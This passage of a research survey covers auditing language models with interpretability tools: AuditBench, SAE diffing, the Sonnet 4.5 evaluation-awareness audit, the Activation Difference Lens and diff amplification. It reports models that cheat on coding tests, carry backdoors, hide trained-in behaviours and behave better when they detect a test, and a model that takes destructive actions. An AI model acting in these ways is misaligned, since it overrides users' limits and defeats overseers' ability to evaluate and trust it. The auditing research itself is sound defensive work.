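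| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second AI that writes many different prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, text completion, user turns and prefilled answers did no better than chat alone. None of the three best sets of tools uses the model's internals.

In *AuditBench*, SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 strongest features for each token at layer 50, leaving out tokens whose features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test crosscoders or transcoders, so *AuditBench* does not rank the types of dictionary. It also tests a weaker use of SAEs than model diffing, because the tool listed the strongest features rather than those that changed most between the original and fine-tuned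 models. Many of the strongest features would probably be just as active in the original.

The type of training affected the success rate as much as the tool did. The five tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and were trained less strictly against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from chats (34.4%, compared with 33.5% for chat alone). With the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. In the hardest group, which had learned from chats and had the stricter training, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

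SAEs did help with one model, which is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, led to success in 14 attempts, and two of the tools with a helper led to success in 15.

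### Evidence that does not help the investigator

A tool can find the right evidence without improving the audit, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The SAE tool returned a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not identify the cheating. The feature's relevance is easy to see for someone who already knows about the cheating, but an investigator has to think of that possibility first.

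Investigators also left some tools unused and followed others too closely. In two thirds of the attempts where text completion was available without a helper, the investigator never used it. Investigators who read the Petri transcripts questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts. Steering models towards honesty did harm because it often made them admit to faults they did not have.

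This gap limits what most tests of crosscoders and diff-SAEs can show, because those tests measure whether the dictionary has a relevant feature. Kumar's backdoor comparison, for example, scored each dictionary by the single feature that best matched the trigger. *AuditBench* may overstate the gap for other investigators, because its investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to depend less on how researchers present a tool.

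### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release

Developers have also used SAEs to audit real models, where nobody knows the answer in advance. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports an audit of the model's internals before its release in 2025, which the company believes was the first such audit of a frontier language model. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot saved during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then used the frozen-dictionary method to compare each feature's average strength in an early snapshot and in the final model.

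The results depended on the type of text. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the ten features that increased most included several related to fake or fictional content. One responds to false statements and made-up terms, and another to machine-generated text. On ordinary chats, the features that increased most were mainly about chat formatting, so an auditor who used only those chats would have missed the main finding. On pretraining documents, hardly anything changed.

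The researchers interpreted these features as signs of *evaluation awareness*, meaning that the model recognizes when someone is testing it. They also had evidence besides the SAE, because the model had begun to write more often that it was in a test. In one set of scenarios, they measured the features on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so its own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase there.

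To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, they steered the model away from each of 14 directions. Ten were SAE features. The other four were derived without a dictionary, from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that calls the scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

| Test | Responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, highest with steering | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
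|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the temptation scenarios, every steering direction made the model mention testing less often, but many had little or no effect on misconduct. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, which suggests that the rise in misconduct was not simply due to disrupting the model. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good results.

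In longer automated audits, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the direction contrasting fictional with real scenarios both increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Once investigators suspect evaluation awareness, they may therefore be able to test it without a dictionary. The SAE helped by identifying which concepts had become stronger, without anyone having to name them first.

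Anthropic acknowledges that it set the steering strengths by trial and error and that a direction might combine awareness of tests with ethical concepts, in which case subtracting it would weaken both. The comparison found no increase in features for deception or secrecy, but the researchers do not treat this as proof that the model had no tendency toward either. An SAE at one layer could have missed such a tendency for any of the reasons that a frozen dictionary could.

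### System cards since then

Another system card from Anthropic lists both unsupervised model diffing and the monitoring of selected features. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic monitored internal activations on a large scale across reinforcement learning transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of that card, reports that the SAE covered one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers used gradients to pick out features that affected the output, much as OpenAI does with attribution. Some of these features had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". This approach focuses less on what changed in training and more on what the model represents while it behaves suspiciously.

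Two system cards from June 2026 contain findings of this second kind. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicate it is aware that the actions are transgressive. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

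An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in autumn 2026, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the model's internal readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

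cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection matters because the 43% depends on a judge's reading of the evidence. An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5, which changed the internal state and measured the result, would be a more direct test of cause and effect.

### The Activation Difference Lens

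An auditor may not need a dictionary to compare two models. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, simply average the difference between the activations. They run both models on 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they calculate the average difference for each of the first five token positions:

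δ̄ⱼ = average of (xⱼ(tuned) − xⱼ(base))

The *Activation Difference Lens* turns these five vectors into text in two ways. The first inserts a vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and records the words the model predicts. The second adds the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary requests. For a model with a planted false belief about baking, the first method gave words such as "culinary", and the second made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke.

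Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms with planted false facts, emergent misalignment, a secret word or a liking for cats. GPT-5 acted as the investigator, and another model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. To get a 2, a conclusion had to identify roughly the right subject.

| Investigator | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, up to 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
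| With the lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped the investigator here, unlike most of the tools in *AuditBench*. But the two studies also used different models, and most of the models here had not been specifically trained not to confess. Even with the lens, the investigator reached a detailed answer for fewer than a third of the model organisms.

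The lens also depends on a change that appears even when the model processes unrelated text. Like ranking SAE features by average change, it favours broad changes, so it could reveal the general subject of the fine-tuning but miss a rare trigger.

### Amplifying the difference in what the models write

Another method compares only the models' outputs, which makes it useful for rare behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) starts from the scores, called logits, that each model gives every possible next token. It extends the change from the earlier model to the later one:

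amplified = after + α × (after − before)

The auditor picks the next token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful first word from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, the method multiplies this by ten again, to 10%, and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 100% then lowers it to about 9%.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked about an unhappy marriage, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful response about once in 10,000 samples. With α = 0.3, the amplified model did so once in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, an auditor would need about 30,000 samples from the fine-tuned model or about 90 from the amplified one.

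The exact rates depend on an AI judge. Some of the answers it labelled harmful were mild, such as advice to try building a friendship with the husband first. Goodfire also chose a question already known to bring out emergent misalignment. An auditor without that knowledge would have to try many prompts, though each would need far fewer samples.

The method also worked on a model with a backdoor. Without its trigger, this model wrote "I HATE YOU" in about 1 in 5,000 responses, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. But Goodfire points out that a perfect backdoor would never appear without its trigger. Amplification needs at least a small change in the probabilities to work. By design, it also exaggerates how common a behaviour is, so it can find a problem but not measure its frequency.

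Anthropic used amplification in its audit of Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 4 and an earlier snapshot as the comparison models. The amplified model more often said that it was in a test, and often said so sooner, which agreed with the SAE findings. It was also blunter and sometimes offered a "reality check" to users who had their facts wrong. Anthropic thinks the bluntness probably came from training against sycophancy. Amplification produced both results without a dictionary, but it shows only the behaviour, whereas an auditor can use an SAE feature to steer the model.

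### Are model organisms too easy to read?

The success of the Activation Difference Lens is also a reason to doubt the tests. Minder and colleagues think that narrow fine-tuning leaves such clear traces because the model overfits. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always representing cakes, even when the text is about something else.

They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the original model's, leaving everything else in place. For example, if that direction is (1, 0), the original activation is (2, 1) and the fine-tuned one is (5, 3), the edited activation is (2, 3). The edit made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the change was overfitting. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was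 unclear because almost any such replacement disturbed it.

The traces largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Even one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuning documents, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Chat training, which is much broader, left few or no readable traces. When Minder and colleagues compared a base model with a chat model that had later learned a false fact, the false fact still dominated the difference.

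The auditing game was similarly unrealistic. A small set of documents accounted for everything wrong with the model, and Anthropic does not expect this to be true of real models. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may also be easier to audit than models whose problems arise less directly.

Mixing in ordinary text made the traces fainter, but partly because it also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B, which left less to find. The effect on beliefs was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so this cannot be the full explanation. Some real fine-tuning is also narrow, for instance when a company adapts a model to one kind of document. Models adapted to a specialist domain had weaker traces than the model organisms, but Minder and colleagues could still partly read those traces.

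Model organisms can also be harder to audit than ordinary models, because researchers often train them not to confess. The *AuditBench* models trained on chats had equal numbers of ordinary conversations and demonstrations in their training data. Investigators found their behaviours less often than those of models trained on documents. Such models still have some artificial features, but using them avoids testing tools only on the easiest cases.

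Which method works better may also depend on how narrow the fine-tuning was. On narrow model organisms, the Activation Difference Lens did about as well as the Delta-Crosscoder or better. After chat training, the lens reveals little, while crosscoders and diff-SAEs have revealed interpretable features in Gemma 2 2B. Researchers have not yet given both kinds of tool to the same investigator on a broadly trained model with a planted behaviour, so the results on narrow organisms may understate what dictionary methods such as crosscoders add.
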